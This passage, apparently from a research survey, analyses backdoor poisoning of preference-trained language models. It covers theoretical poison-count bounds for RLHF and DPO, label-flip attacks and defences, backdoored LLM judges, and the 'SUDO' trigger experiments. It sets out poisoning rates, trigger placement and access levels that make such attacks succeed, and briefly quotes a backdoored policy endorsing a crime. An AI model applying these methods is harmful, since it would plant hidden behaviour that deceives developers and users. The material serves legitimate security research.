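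Both learners also reach their exact optimum, so the long time PPO takes to sample a planted answer no longer matters. That delay was the main reason to expect PPO to resist a backdoor.

### How a count arises

Each learner adds a ridge penalty to its preference loss. The reward model's penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2$, which pulls the reward towards zero. DPO's penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_\mu\|^2$, where $\theta_\mu$ are the reference weights, so it pulls the policy towards the reference model.

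With no clean data, the poison has only this pull to overcome. Suppose the attacker's target reward weights $\omega^\dagger$ give the chosen answer in a poisoned pair a reward $x$ higher than the rejected one. At the end of training, the pair pushes the weights towards the target with strength $x/(1+e^x)$. This push is weak when $x$ is small, because the two answers have nearly the same reward, and when $x$ is large, because the model already strongly favours the chosen answer. It is strongest when $x$ is about 1.28, where it reaches about 0.28. Nika and colleagues call this maximum $\xi_{\max}$.

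The poisoned pairs must offset a ridge penalty term of $\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2$, so the attacker needs $\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2/\xi_{\max}$ of them, rounded up. For DPO, the same reasoning gives about $\lambda d^2/\xi_{\max}$ pairs, where $d = \|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\|$ is the distance between the target and reference weights. Allowing a tolerance around the target reduces $d$ slightly.

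When the dataset also contains clean data, the bounds for both methods depend on it. For RLHF, Nika and colleagues prove that a number of poisoned pairs proportional to the size of the clean dataset, $\bar n$, is enough. A second RLHF bound replaces the length of $\omega^\dagger$ with $\beta^2$ times the squared divergence between the target and reference policies, plus a term for the clean data. That term is proportional to $\bar n$ in the theorem's statement but to $\bar n^2$ at the end of its proof. For DPO, the sufficient number grows with $\bar n\beta + \lambda$ and with the distance between the target policy and the policy that clean data alone would produce.

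These are all upper bounds, which give a number of pairs that suffices. Only DPO has a lower bound, a number below which the attack must fail:

$$\hat n_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{\xi_{\max}}\big(d - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2 - \bar n$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is the squared radius of the tolerated region around the target weights. Oddly, a larger clean dataset lowers the bound, because the proof subtracts $\bar n$ to cover the attacker's best case, in which every clean pair is already ideal poison. But honest pairs that prefer refusals would make the attack harder.

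### The comparison theorem

Theorem 6.1 divides the lower bound for DPO by an upper bound for RLHF. When each training example is a single answer to a prompt, the result is

$$\hat n_{\mathrm{DPO}} \ge \kappa_1\,\hat n_{\mathrm{RLHF}}, \qquad \kappa_1 = \frac{\frac{\lambda}{\xi_{\max}}\big(d-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2 - \bar n}{\frac{1}{\xi_{\max}}\big(\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar n\|\omega^\dagger\|\big)}$$

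with the denominator rounded up to a whole number. If $\kappa_1$ is 5, DPO needs at least five times as many poisoned pairs. Nika and colleagues observe that $\kappa_1$ rises with $d$, and conclude that the further the target lies from the reference model, the less susceptible DPO is relative to RLHF. In their account, DPO has a stronger tendency to stay near the reference.

If $\kappa_1$ is below 1, the theorem doesn't establish which method is easier to poison, since "at least a tenth as many" is compatible with ten times as many. If $\kappa_1$ is zero or negative, which happens whenever $\bar n$ is larger than the first term of the numerator, the theorem gives no information. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this case, but they think the condition for a positive $\kappa_1$ is easy to meet because a target policy usually differs a great deal from the reference.

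That seems doubtful for a backdoor. The difference between two answers' feature vectors has length at most 2, so a shift of $d = 5$ can multiply one answer's odds against another by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This change took the planted answer from 0.1% to 96% in the earlier worked example. With λ = 1 and an exact target, the lower bound at $d = 5$ is not positive for any clean dataset of more than about 90 pairs. For the Anthropic harmlessness set, which has 42,537 pairs, $\kappa_1$ is positive only when $d$ exceeds about 109. If β is 0.1 and the reward and policy use the same features, $\kappa_1$ doesn't reach 1 until $d$ is about 8,600. At $d = 5$, λ would have to exceed about 470 to make the bound positive for this set.

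This weakness comes partly from the method of proof. The RLHF bound assumes that every clean pair opposes the attack as strongly as possible, while the DPO bound assumes that the same pairs help it. A small $\kappa_1$ on a large dataset is therefore not evidence that DPO is easier to poison.

### Where DPO's advantage comes from

Without clean data, the two counts can be compared exactly. Nika and colleagues don't make the following calculation, but it follows from their own results. If the reward and the policy use the same features, the reward weights that produce the target policy are $\omega^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu)$, so their length is $\beta d$. With an exact target, $\kappa_1$ then reduces to

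$$\kappa_1 = \frac{\lambda d^2}{\lambda \beta^2 d^2} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}$$

apart from rounding. The distance cancels. With a tolerance, $\kappa_1$ does rise with distance, as the paper has it, but only towards $1/\beta^2$, and adding clean data never takes it higher. The table gives the counts for λ = 10 and $d$ = 10.

| β | Pairs needed against RLHF | Pairs needed against DPO | DPO count ÷ RLHF count |
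|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 3,592 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 898 | 3,592 | 4 |
| 1 | 3,592 | 3,592 | 1 |
| 2 | 14,365 | 3,592 | 0.25 |

The number of poisoned pairs DPO needs does not change with β, because the policy weights must always move the same distance against the same pull. The number RLHF needs falls as β falls. A smaller β weakens the penalty for leaving the reference model, so a smaller reward produces the same policy, and the ridge penalty on the reward model depends only on the size of the reward.

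Substituting $w = \beta(\theta-\theta_\mu)$ into the DPO loss shows why. The preference part becomes identical to the reward model's loss, and the ridge part becomes $\frac{\lambda}{2\beta^2}\|w\|^2$. In this theory, DPO is therefore the same regression as reward modelling, but with a ridge penalty $1/\beta^2$ times as strong, or 100 times at β = 0.1. Strengthening the reward model's penalty by that factor would make RLHF exactly as hard to poison as DPO, which is consistent with the two methods having the same optimum.

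So the theorem compares two amounts of regularization as much as two training methods. The DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues has no ridge term. If a DPO run doesn't add one, the theory gives little reason to expect the advantage. Early stopping and small learning rates also keep a policy near its starting point, but the bounds don't cover them.

### Reversed labels

An attacker who can only reverse existing labels is closer to a corrupted judge than one who can invent pairs. Nika and colleagues left that case for future work, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies it for DPO with the same log-linear policies. The paper shows that reversing a label changes the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector, β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the policy's current weights. A similar identity holds for a reward model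 with linear rewards. The attacker must then find the smallest set of labels whose vectors add up to the required change. This problem is computationally hard in general, and a judge that reverses its verdict wherever a trigger appears does not choose its reversals by solving it.

Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean DPO loss at the target weights, the attacker must reverse at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ labels to reach the target exactly. The gradient is a sum over the clean pairs, so when many of them oppose the target, the required number grows with the dataset. This is the behaviour one would expect, and the lower bound for added pairs lacks it. (Their paper credits Nika and colleagues with showing that the poison must grow linearly with the clean data, but the earlier result is only that a linear amount suffices.)

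For example, suppose 212 triggered pairs all prefer refusal, have the same feature difference of length 2, and are the only pairs that affect behaviour under the trigger. If there is no ridge penalty and the target puts the planted answer one reward point ahead, each honest pair contributes a gradient of length 2β × 0.73, and the bound requires reversing 155 of the 212 labels, or 73%. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same share.

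Ridge penalty aside, a smaller β makes the attack easier, as it did in the experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues. In the example, multiplying the planted answer's odds by 22,000 takes a one-point lead and 73% reversed labels at β = 0.1, but a five-point lead and over 99% reversed labels at β = 0.5. Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller β weakens each reversed label, so that cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may take more of them, but it weakens the honest pairs too, and the two effects offset each other. The ridge penalty works in the other direction, because its share of the bound grows as $1/\beta$. Which effect dominates depends on how large λ is relative to the data.

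### Guarantees for robust training

The same three researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), turned the identity into a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They rank the pairs by how far a reversed label could move the gradient, which depends only on β and the distance between the two answers' features. They then either drop the $K$ highest-ranked pairs or give high-ranking pairs less weight. Here $K$ is an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. The developer doesn't need to know which labels are false, but does need to know $K$, which for a corrupted judge depends on a trigger nobody has found. Pairs that set a plain refusal against plain compliance probably rank high, so the defence may also discard some of the clearest safety data.

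The guarantee limits how far training with at most $K$ reversed labels can drift from training on clean data, whichever labels are reversed. It is loose in realistic dimensions. With 42,537 pairs, $K$ = 212, β = 0.1 and feature differences of the maximum length, the bound on the gradient error is about 0.003. Dividing this by a curvature constant, which is at most β² over the number of feature dimensions, gives a bound on the change in the weights. With 1,000 dimensions, the weights could still move by about 300, while a shift of 5 is enough for the backdoor in the worked example.

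Other work bounds the quality of the final policy. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) proves a bound on its method's shortfall from the ideal that grows with the square root of the corrupted share of the data, and notes that the rate is the same for a single model. Cutting the corrupted share tenfold would therefore lower the bound only about threefold.

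Such a guarantee can hold even if the backdoor works every time, because it concerns average performance. Suppose 0.5% of prompts contain the trigger, the policy always misbehaves on them, and rewards run from 0 to 1. The backdoor then lowers the average reward by at most 0.005. The square root of 0.005 is about 0.07, so even with every other factor in the bound set to 1, the guarantee would allow a loss about 14 times as large.

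Nika and colleagues also measure an attack's success by an average. They weight the distance between policies on each prompt, which is at most 2, by how often the prompt occurs. If triggered prompts make up 0.5% of the total, a perfectly backdoored policy and a clean one are at most 0.01 apart, so an attacker with a tolerance of 0.01 would count as successful without adding any pairs. To describe a hidden trigger, the theory would need a separate condition on triggered prompts and a requirement that behaviour on all other prompts stay the same.

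The simplified models also leave out how widely a backdoor generalizes across prompts. With fixed features, the policy can learn "harmful answers are better when the trigger is present" only if some combination of features already represents that rule, and the rule then applies to every prompt with those features. In a real network, training changes the features, so experiments are needed to determine whether a few hundred poisoned pairs produce a general rule or a narrow one.

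## Experiments that plant a backdoor in the judge

Nika and colleagues' attacker adds preference pairs, and Yang and colleagues' attacker reverses labels, but an attacker who works through a judge has to corrupt the judge first. Tong and colleagues ran the main experiments on whether an attacker can do this. Their judges grade finished models, as on a public leaderboard, so the results don't show whether a backdoor passes from a judge to a model trained on its judgments.

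### Planting the trigger

Their main judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 items from a public dataset called Feedback-Collection. Each item contains an instruction, an answer, a rubric, written feedback and a score from 1 to 5. They corrupted 10% of the items with a trigger, which was either a rare word ("cf"), a style of writing or a particular sentence structure.

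The researchers corrupted the items differently depending on how much access the attacker had. Minimal access represents someone who posts text on websites that a developer later collects. This attacker controls the text but not the score, so the researchers added the trigger only to answers that already had the top score. Partial access represents a dishonest annotator, who adds the trigger to randomly selected items and changes their scores to 5. With full access, the attacker supplies the finished judge, for example as a download, and can choose which items to poison. In this case, the researchers poisoned only items with lower scores and raised those scores to 5, so that only the trigger could explain the new score.

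To test the judge, the researchers needed answers that contained the trigger, so they fine-tuned a separate model, Llama-3-8B, on conversations that all contained it until the model wrote the trigger every time. This model answered 80 test prompts, and the judge scored the answers. The attack success rate is the share of these answers that the judge scored 5. The answers were poor. GPT-4o-mini, which served as an outside reference, gave them an average score of about 1.6.

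With the rare word and full access, the judge's mean score rose from 1.51 to 4.9, and 93.8% of the answers got a 5. The table gives the attack success rate for each trigger. Its last column covers judges that pick the better of two answers, where success means picking the triggered one.

| Trigger | Scoring judge, minimal access | Scoring judge, partial access | Scoring judge, full access | Pairwise judge, full access |
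|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.25% | 25% | 93.8% | 95% |
| Style | 0% | 85% | 62.5% | 10% |
| Sentence structure | 0% | 10% | 87.5% | 6.25% |

The backdoor barely works when the attacker has minimal access. The 1.25% is one answer out of 80, although the rare-word trigger raised the mean score from 1.31 to 2.33. In that setting, every triggered item in the judge's training data was also a good answer, so training gave the judge little basis for linking high scores to the trigger rather than to quality.

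More access usually helps the attacker, but the style trigger worked better with partial access than with full access. The judge poisoned with partial access also gave clean answers the same score as GPT-4o-mini only 23.8% of the time, down from 42.5% before the poisoning, so part of the attack's apparent success may come from the judge having become erratic in general.

A much smaller dose is enough for the rare word. When the attacker had full access and poisoned 1% of the data (about 1,000 items), the judge gave the top score 81.2% of the time. The paper's detailed results list 76.3% for the same experiment and 67.5% for a 2% dose. Each figure comes from only 80 prompts and could be off by about nine points either way, so the lower rate at the 2% dose is probably noise. In the same detailed results, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 45% to 22.5% at the 1%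 dose but did not change at 10%.

The attack also worked on judges built from other models, with 90% success on Qwen1.5-7B and 78.75% on Llama-3-8B. Tong and colleagues then poisoned Llama-3.1-1B-Guard, a small classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. At a 10% poisoning rate, the share of unsafe text that it passed as safe rose from 45% to 83%. Its accuracy on clean text stayed at 92.7%, so checking clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

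### Where the trigger sits in the judge's input

A judge reads the instruction, the answer and often a rubric, and any of them can carry the trigger. Tong and colleagues tested a rare word as the trigger, with an attacker who had full access. The judge gave a top score 93.75% of the time with the trigger in the answer, 67.5% with it in the rubric and 60% with it in the instruction. They conclude that all three are vulnerable, which is right for grading finished models.

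The figures for triggers in the instruction and the rubric matter much less for training than they seem to, because the same trigger is present when the judge scores every answer to a prompt. If the judge gives every answer a 5, any two answers tie and there is no preference to record. Under GRPO, a group with identical scores produces no update. At a 60% success rate, some answers would get a 5 and others would not, but this variation only adds noise unless it depends on what the answers contain.

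To pass on the "SUDO" backdoor, a judge must reverse its ranking of the answers, and Tong and colleagues did not plant a backdoor that does this. Their poisoned safety classifier comes closest, but it would only rate harmful and harmless text the same. That could still be enough in a system that adds a safety verdict to a helpfulness score, since a compliant answer would win on helpfulness once the safety penalty was gone. The evidence for a full reversal comes from poisoned reward models.

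### Judges that pick a winner

The pairwise judge matters most for DPO because its verdicts are already preference pairs. Tong and colleagues trained pairwise judges on a companion dataset and had them compare the triggered model's answers with those of Gemma-9b-it, a competent open model. A clean judge picked the triggered answers about a fifth of the time. When the trigger was a rare word and the attacker had full access, the poisoned judge picked them 95% of the time. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the rate was 98.8%.

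The dishonest annotator, who had only partial access, had no effect even with the rare word (27.5% before, 25% after). The style and sentence-structure triggers failed even with full access, and the backdoored judge chose answers containing them less often than a clean judge did.

The successfully backdoored pairwise judge also became much worse on clean comparisons, where its agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell from 78.75% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from random choice. If a developer labelled a whole dataset with this judge, the labels would be nearly worthless, and the resulting policy would probably perform visibly badly even without the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that a pairwise judge can have a strong backdoor, but not that such a backdoor can stay hidden.

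The best defence in the paper also gave different results in the two formats. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of a scoring judge and a pairwise judge, both poisoned. The merged judge gave the top score to 0% of triggered answers in the scoring test, down from 93.8%, but still picked the triggered answer in 58.8% of pairwise comparisons. Filtering the judge's inputs did worse. A standard detector, which looks for words that make a text less predictable, flagged 93.75% of the answers with the rare word but also 82.5% of clean ones.

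### From reversed verdicts to poisoned pairs

When a backdoored judge labels a dataset, the damage depends on two shares. Let $t$ be the share of comparisons that contain the trigger and $v$ the share of those in which the judge reverses its verdict. Then

$$\text{effective poisoning rate} = t \times v$$

Suppose the trigger occurs in 1% of the 42,537 prompts in the Anthropic harmlessness set, and the judge reverses 80% of those verdicts. The dataset then has 425 triggered pairs, of which 340 have false labels, for an effective poisoning rate of 0.8%. That is higher than the 0.5% that made Rando and Tramèr's reward model prefer harmful answers, but every triggered pair in their data had a false label, while here 85 keep the correct label and train against the backdoor. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80 to 20 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4 points in favour of the planted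 answer.

Once an attacker has corrupted the judge, the same 1,000 poisoned items can produce false labels in every dataset that the judge ever annotates.

The share of useful bad labels is even smaller, because both answers in a triggered pair may be refusals. If 30% of the triggered pairs contain one harmful and one harmless answer, a judge that reverses the labels on 80% of those pairs produces about 102 useful bad labels, or 0.24% of the dataset.

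Checking the labels would probably not expose the problem. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter judge, agreed with human labels on 67.4% of pairs drawn from Anthropic's data. At that rate, a judge would disagree with people on nearly 14,000 of the 42,537 pairs before anyone tampered with it. Reversing 340 verdicts at random would lower the agreement only to about 67.1%, because some of the reversed verdicts were wrong to begin with. Averaging over both orders of the answers, as Lee and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because the trigger is there in both orders.

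Neither DPO nor PPO can pass on the backdoor through reversed verdicts if $t$ is zero or no judge takes part. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially immune to poisoned preference data when a fixed rule supplies the scores, because training then uses no preference labels. Replacing the rule with a judge allows the backdoor to pass to the trained model again.

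The formula gives a single number only for stored data, as in DPO, where both shares are fixed once labelling ends. When the judge instead scores answers during training, $v$ can rise if the policy begins to write the planted answer.

### What each trigger position teaches the policy

A prompt-side trigger can give the policy a conditional backdoor, but only if the trigger appears in the training prompts. A secret word is unlikely to appear there by accident, so the attacker needs a way to insert it, which is plausible if the developer collects prompts from the public. If the trigger is a topic, it will appear in the prompts without the attacker's help. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) uses the subject of AI as the trigger, and the planted behaviour is an unsolicited negative opinion about AI. However, ordinary users will set off such a backdoor all the time, and someone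 may notice.

A response-side trigger teaches the policy to write the trigger on every kind of prompt, rather than planting a hidden behaviour that a user's signal sets off. This is much like reward hacking, in which a model finds an easily produced feature that raises its score. Once the policy writes the trigger every time, the judge's scores no longer separate its good answers from its bad ones. In Tong and colleagues' strongest case, the judge gave 4.9 to answers that GPT-4o-mini scored at 1.61, so a policy trained against that judge could barely raise its score by improving its answers.

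DPO can learn a response-side trigger only if some of the stored answers contain it. If 1% of the stored answers happen to have the style that the judge overrates, about 842 of the 42,537 pairs contain exactly one such answer. An honest judge that didn't care about the style would pick that answer in about half of these pairs, so its labels for and against the style would cancel out. The backdoored judge picks it in all of them. Only about 421 labels are false, or 1% of the dataset, but all 842 pairs train the model toward the style.

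An attacker who controls both the judge and one of the models it grades, as in *BadJudge*, could have a much larger effect on a dataset with answers from many models. Suppose a dataset has 42,537 pairs, each comparing answers from two of ten models chosen at random, and the attacker's model always writes the trigger "cf". About 8,500 pairs, or one in five, would include the attacker's model. A judge that prefers answers containing the trigger 95% of the time would mark the attacker's answer as better in about 8,100 of them. DPO would easily learn such a common and simple pattern.

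An online method samples answers from the policy being trained, so the attacker's model supplies none of them. If the policy writes "cf" in one answer in a million, the word has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a run that draws 100,000 answers. DPO on a pool of stored answers is therefore more exposed to a backdoor that uses a rare word.

Style triggers probably work better through online reinforcement learning than through DPO, because common styles appear early in the policy's own answers. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the style and sentence-structure triggers worked on scoring judges, which online training can use directly, but failed on pairwise judges, which produce DPO's labels. The experiment was small and used only one judge model in the pairwise case, and a developer can also turn scores into pairs, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

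Text in a response can exploit weaknesses in a judge that nobody planted. TechTalks' *LLM-as-a-judge easily fooled by a single token, study finds* (2025) reports that small, meaningless inputs can lead a judge to a wrong decision in the kind of system that trains reasoning models, where the judge compares the policy's answer with a correct one and returns a reward. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that DPO made a model exploit known biases of a reward model more often, including biases held out for testing.

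### Policies trained on a tampered judge's labels

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on the verdicts of a judge with a planted trigger. Two studies from 2026 come close by training a policy on pairs labeled by a deliberately biased judge, but the bias is always active.

Ding and colleagues changed their judge's rubric and left its weights alone. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the rubric over many rounds. The researchers kept only versions that gave at least as much agreement with human labels on a benchmark as the original, and from these they chose the version that gave the least agreement on a second, target dataset. On the harmlessness task that they later used for training, agreement rose from 67.4% to 69.1% on the benchmark and fell from 69.8% to 62.7% on the target. The largest drop on any target was 27.9 percentage points. In a blind comparison, people and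 other models judged the edited rubrics better than the original.

The researchers then labelled pairs under both rubrics, trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the two policies' answers. If the rubric had made no difference, the policy trained under the edited one would have won about half the time. When trained and tested on the target data, it won 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. Across all settings, its win rate ranged from 23.9% to 43.1%. In one case, the edited rubric led the judge to favour short answers, and the policy replied with a single token to questions that needed a short explanation.

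Of the published results, this is the clearest evidence that a tampered judge's preferences pass through DPO into a policy. It is weaker evidence about rare triggers, because the edited rubric changed many labels. Agreement fell by 7.1 points, so at least 7% of the labels changed, roughly nine times the effective rate in the "SUDO" example, and the changes all pushed in a consistent direction. The target dataset does act a little like a trigger, since the judge passes its checks everywhere else, but the effect on the policy was not limited to that dataset. When Ding and colleagues trained on the harmlessness benchmark alone and tested on it, the policy trained under the edited rubric won only 33.7% of comparisons, even though the judge's agreement with people on that benchmark had not fallen. Two judges can agree with people equally often and still disagree with each other on many pairs,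 and DPO learns from the label on each pair.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a biased judge label text unrelated to its bias. An unmodified student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five short lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model, instructed that it loved a certain animal. The researchers computed how much more probable each list was under that instruction than under a neutral one, and labelled the list with the largest difference "chosen" and the one with the smallest "rejected". They trained the student on these pairs, then asked it for its favourite animal. As a check, they trained another student with all the labels swapped.

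The labels worked for cats and lions but not for pandas. After DPO, the student with normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student with swapped labels on 82% of the questions for cats and 96% for lions, but on only 52% for pandas, which is chance. The gap between normal and swapped students was about 11 times as large after DPO as after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen lists for cats, and about 6 times as large for lions. Part of that difference may be due to the amount of data, since DPO used up to 30,000 examples and fine-tuning used 10,000. The comparison did not include an online method.

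That judge is unlike any a developer would use, because the researchers read its internal probabilities and subtracted those of a neutral judge. They also tried the ordinary set-up, in which the judge reads two lists and names the better one. With a judge biased only by its instructions, the student trained on normal labels beat the student trained on swapped labels on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so any bias that reached the student was the reverse of the judge's. Judges that had also been fine-tuned to love the animal did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

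The result bears on the claim that a trigger absent from the training data can do no harm. A judge's bias can sometimes affect its verdicts about unrelated text, and Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar effect when a judge's scores train a policy with GRPO. If a dormant backdoor also affected such verdicts, a policy could pick up some of it from prompts that never contain the trigger, and an effective poisoning rate of zero would no longer guarantee safety. There is little reason to expect this, because the bias in both studies was active while the judge worked, and Magistrali and colleagues' effect became unreliable once the judge compared answers in the usual way. But nobody has yet run the experiment with a trigger.

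## Experiments with a poisoned reward model and PPO

When a developer trains a reward model on a corrupted judge's verdicts and then runs PPO, the backdoor has to pass through the reward model and then the policy to reach a user. Several groups have poisoned the preference pairs directly, without a judge, and traced the effect through to the final policy. An early example is *BadGPT* (2023), which claims to be the first backdoor attack on reinforcement learning for language models. It added the word "cf" to some prompts in a sentiment task. The reward model learned to score the wrong sentiment highly when the word was present, and the policy learned the same error.

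Rando and Tramèr posted a much fuller study in November 2023. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the results are early evidence about models several generations behind current ones.

### What the reward model learns

In each poisoned pair, Rando and Tramèr appended "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the two labels. They trained reward models at six poisoning rates and tested each on about 2,200 held-out conversations, once as written and once with the trigger added. The table gives the share of triggered conversations in which the harmless answer still received the higher reward.

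| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | 7B, random pairs | 7B, most harmful pairs | 7B, one topic | 13B, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | – | – | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
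| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 26.9% | – | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, the accuracy of every 7B model stayed between 73% and 75%, so an ordinary evaluation would have caught nothing.

The accuracies on triggered pairs make the attack look weaker than it is, because even a complete reversal would not bring accuracy down to zero. A reward model that ranks 74.4% of ordinary pairs correctly, and reverses every ranking when the trigger is present, would rank 25.6% of triggered pairs correctly. At 5% poisoning, the 7B model ranked 28.2% correctly, which is about 95% of the way to a complete reversal. At 0.5%, with only 212 poisoned pairs, it was about two-thirds of the way there.

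Neither model size nor the choice of trigger made a clear difference. Six other strings, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well as "SUDO". The oracle attack, Rando and Tramèr's name for poisoning the most harmful conversations, did worse than random selection at a 0.5% poisoning rate and nine points better at 3%. These gaps are larger than their summary implies, but they have no consistent direction and could easily be variation between training runs.

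### What the policy learns

To test the policies, Rando and Tramèr generated answers to 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger before scoring so that any difference in scores would come from the answers. They judge success by how far apart the two sets of scores are, and don't report an attack success rate.

For both model sizes, the backdoor emerged at a poisoning rate of 5%, ten times the rate at which the reward model began to prefer harmful answers, and grew stronger at 10%. The change seems to have been abrupt. In one published sample, a user asks how to plant a mayor's DNA at a crime scene. With the trigger present, the 13B policy trained at 4% still objects, while the one trained at 5% calls it a good way to frame him.

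The reward model was already about 90% reversed at 4%, so something else must explain the step from 4% to 5%. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's margin in favour of harmful answers widened as they added poison. Since the ideal policy depends exponentially on that margin divided by β, a modest widening can turn a rare answer into the usual one. PPO also makes further harmful answers more likely each time it reinforces one. Both effects would produce a threshold, but the experiments don't measure them separately.

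A 5% threshold is difficult for a corrupted judge to reach. If the judge reverses 80% of its verdicts on triggered prompts, the trigger has to appear in about one prompt in 16 for the judge to mislabel 5% of the pairs, and a secret word that common would be hard to hide.

Rando and Tramèr then looked for ways to succeed with less, running each variation on the 7B policy at a 3% poisoning rate:

- **Longer training.** Two epochs of PPO (two passes over the prompts) produced a working backdoor, but a weaker one than a single epoch at 5%. The policy saw about 2,550 triggered prompts in the two epochs, against 2,127 in the single epoch at 5%, so they infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. The reward model was also less thoroughly reversed at 3%, which could explain the same result.
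- **A single topic.** Poisoning only conversations about one subject, such as murder, succeeded. The policy misbehaved reliably on that subject and much less on others.
- **Oracle selection.** They plot the scores from this run but draw no conclusion from it. When they list what lets an attacker use less poison, they name longer training and a single topic and leave oracle selection out.
- **Helpfulness data.** They suspected that a policy trained only to be harmless might simply learn to abstain, which would smother the backdoor. Adding helpfulness data to the reward model and PPO changed nothing.

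The single-topic result shows that a backdoor can become narrower as well as weaker when it passes from the reward model to the policy. The reward model poisoned on one topic at 3% was right on only 30.2% of triggered pairs. If the test conversations covered all topics, as they did for the random attack, that reward model applied the rule well beyond murder, but the policy learned it mainly for murder.

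Even so, PPO spread the backdoor more widely than supervised fine-tuning alone, which did not produce a universal backdoor at the 5% and 10% poisoning rates where the full pipeline did.

All of these policies were rather odd assistants. The clean 7B policy answered a question about running someone over with "Sorry, what?", and in several samples the policies poisoned at 10% answered ordinary prompts with an ellipsis. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their pipeline is brittle and can produce useless text. They found that the poison did not reduce harmlessness on clean prompts, but a useless answer such as an ellipsis is also harmless. At the 10% rate, a developer might well have noticed that something was wrong without typing the trigger.

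### Why the backdoor fades between the two models

Rando and Tramèr's main explanation is that the attacker can't control the policy's answers during PPO, which leads to the sampling problem described earlier. They also suggest that the method resists poison because it has to work even though annotators often honestly disagree about which of two answers is less harmful. This second explanation fits their results poorly, because the reward model is the part that learns from the noisy labels, and 0.5% poisoning was enough to corrupt it.

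Some of their assumptions help the attacker. They reuse the same prompts in both stages, fine-tune the starting policy on poisoned data, and assume that nobody checks the labels and that a single annotator both writes a prompt and ranks its answers. They claim in a footnote that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but they give no figures.

Other features of the experiment also limited the attacker. The answers in Anthropic's dataset came from other models, so the attacker could not look for prompts on which the target itself was weak. The developer also did not collect new comparisons as the policy changed. Rando and Tramèr expect that an attack on a full training run with fresh data might behave differently, but they do not say whether it would be stronger or weaker. A judge that keeps labelling the policy's latest answers could reward harmful ones soon after they first appeared.

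### Poisoning the starting policy as well

The footnote matters because it determines whether an attacker who can reach only the reward model has a realistic chance of success. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026) varied the two kinds of poison separately on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison an example, they added a fixed, ordinary-looking sentence to the request as the trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The poisoning rate for this stage is a percentage of the refusals only, so 2% means 90 examples, less than 0.4% of the fine-tuning data. For the reward model and PPO, they used Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, adding the trigger and swapping the labels in a random share of them. The attack success rate is the percentage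 of 250 held-out harmful requests, all containing the trigger, that the final policy agreed to. The researchers judged this by reading the answers, and they counted a bare offer to help as agreement.

| Poison in fine-tuning | Poison in reward-model and PPO data | Attack success on triggered requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of refusals | PPO not yet run | over 90% |
| 2% of refusals | none | near zero |
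| none | 5% of pairs | near zero |
| 2% of refusals | 5% of pairs | high, except on Qwen3 1.7B |

PPO with a clean reward model removed the fine-tuned backdoor from every model. A poisoned reward model had almost no effect when the starting policy was clean. Combining a fine-tuned backdoor with a poisoned reward model worked, and for Llama-3 8B, poisoning just 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, was enough when 5% of the pairs were also poisoned. The attack failed on Qwen3 1.7B in every setting, even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, but it worked on the larger Qwen3 models. The researchers attribute the failure to the smaller model's limited capacity.

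The paper labels its grid of success rates across both poisoning rates as results for Qwen3 1.7B. That label can't be right, because the grid shows the combined attack largely succeeding and the paper calls Qwen3 1.7B entirely resistant. The main finding doesn't depend on the grid. For Llama-3 8B, a clean reward model's scores for triggered and ordinary answers moved apart only when both kinds of poison were present.

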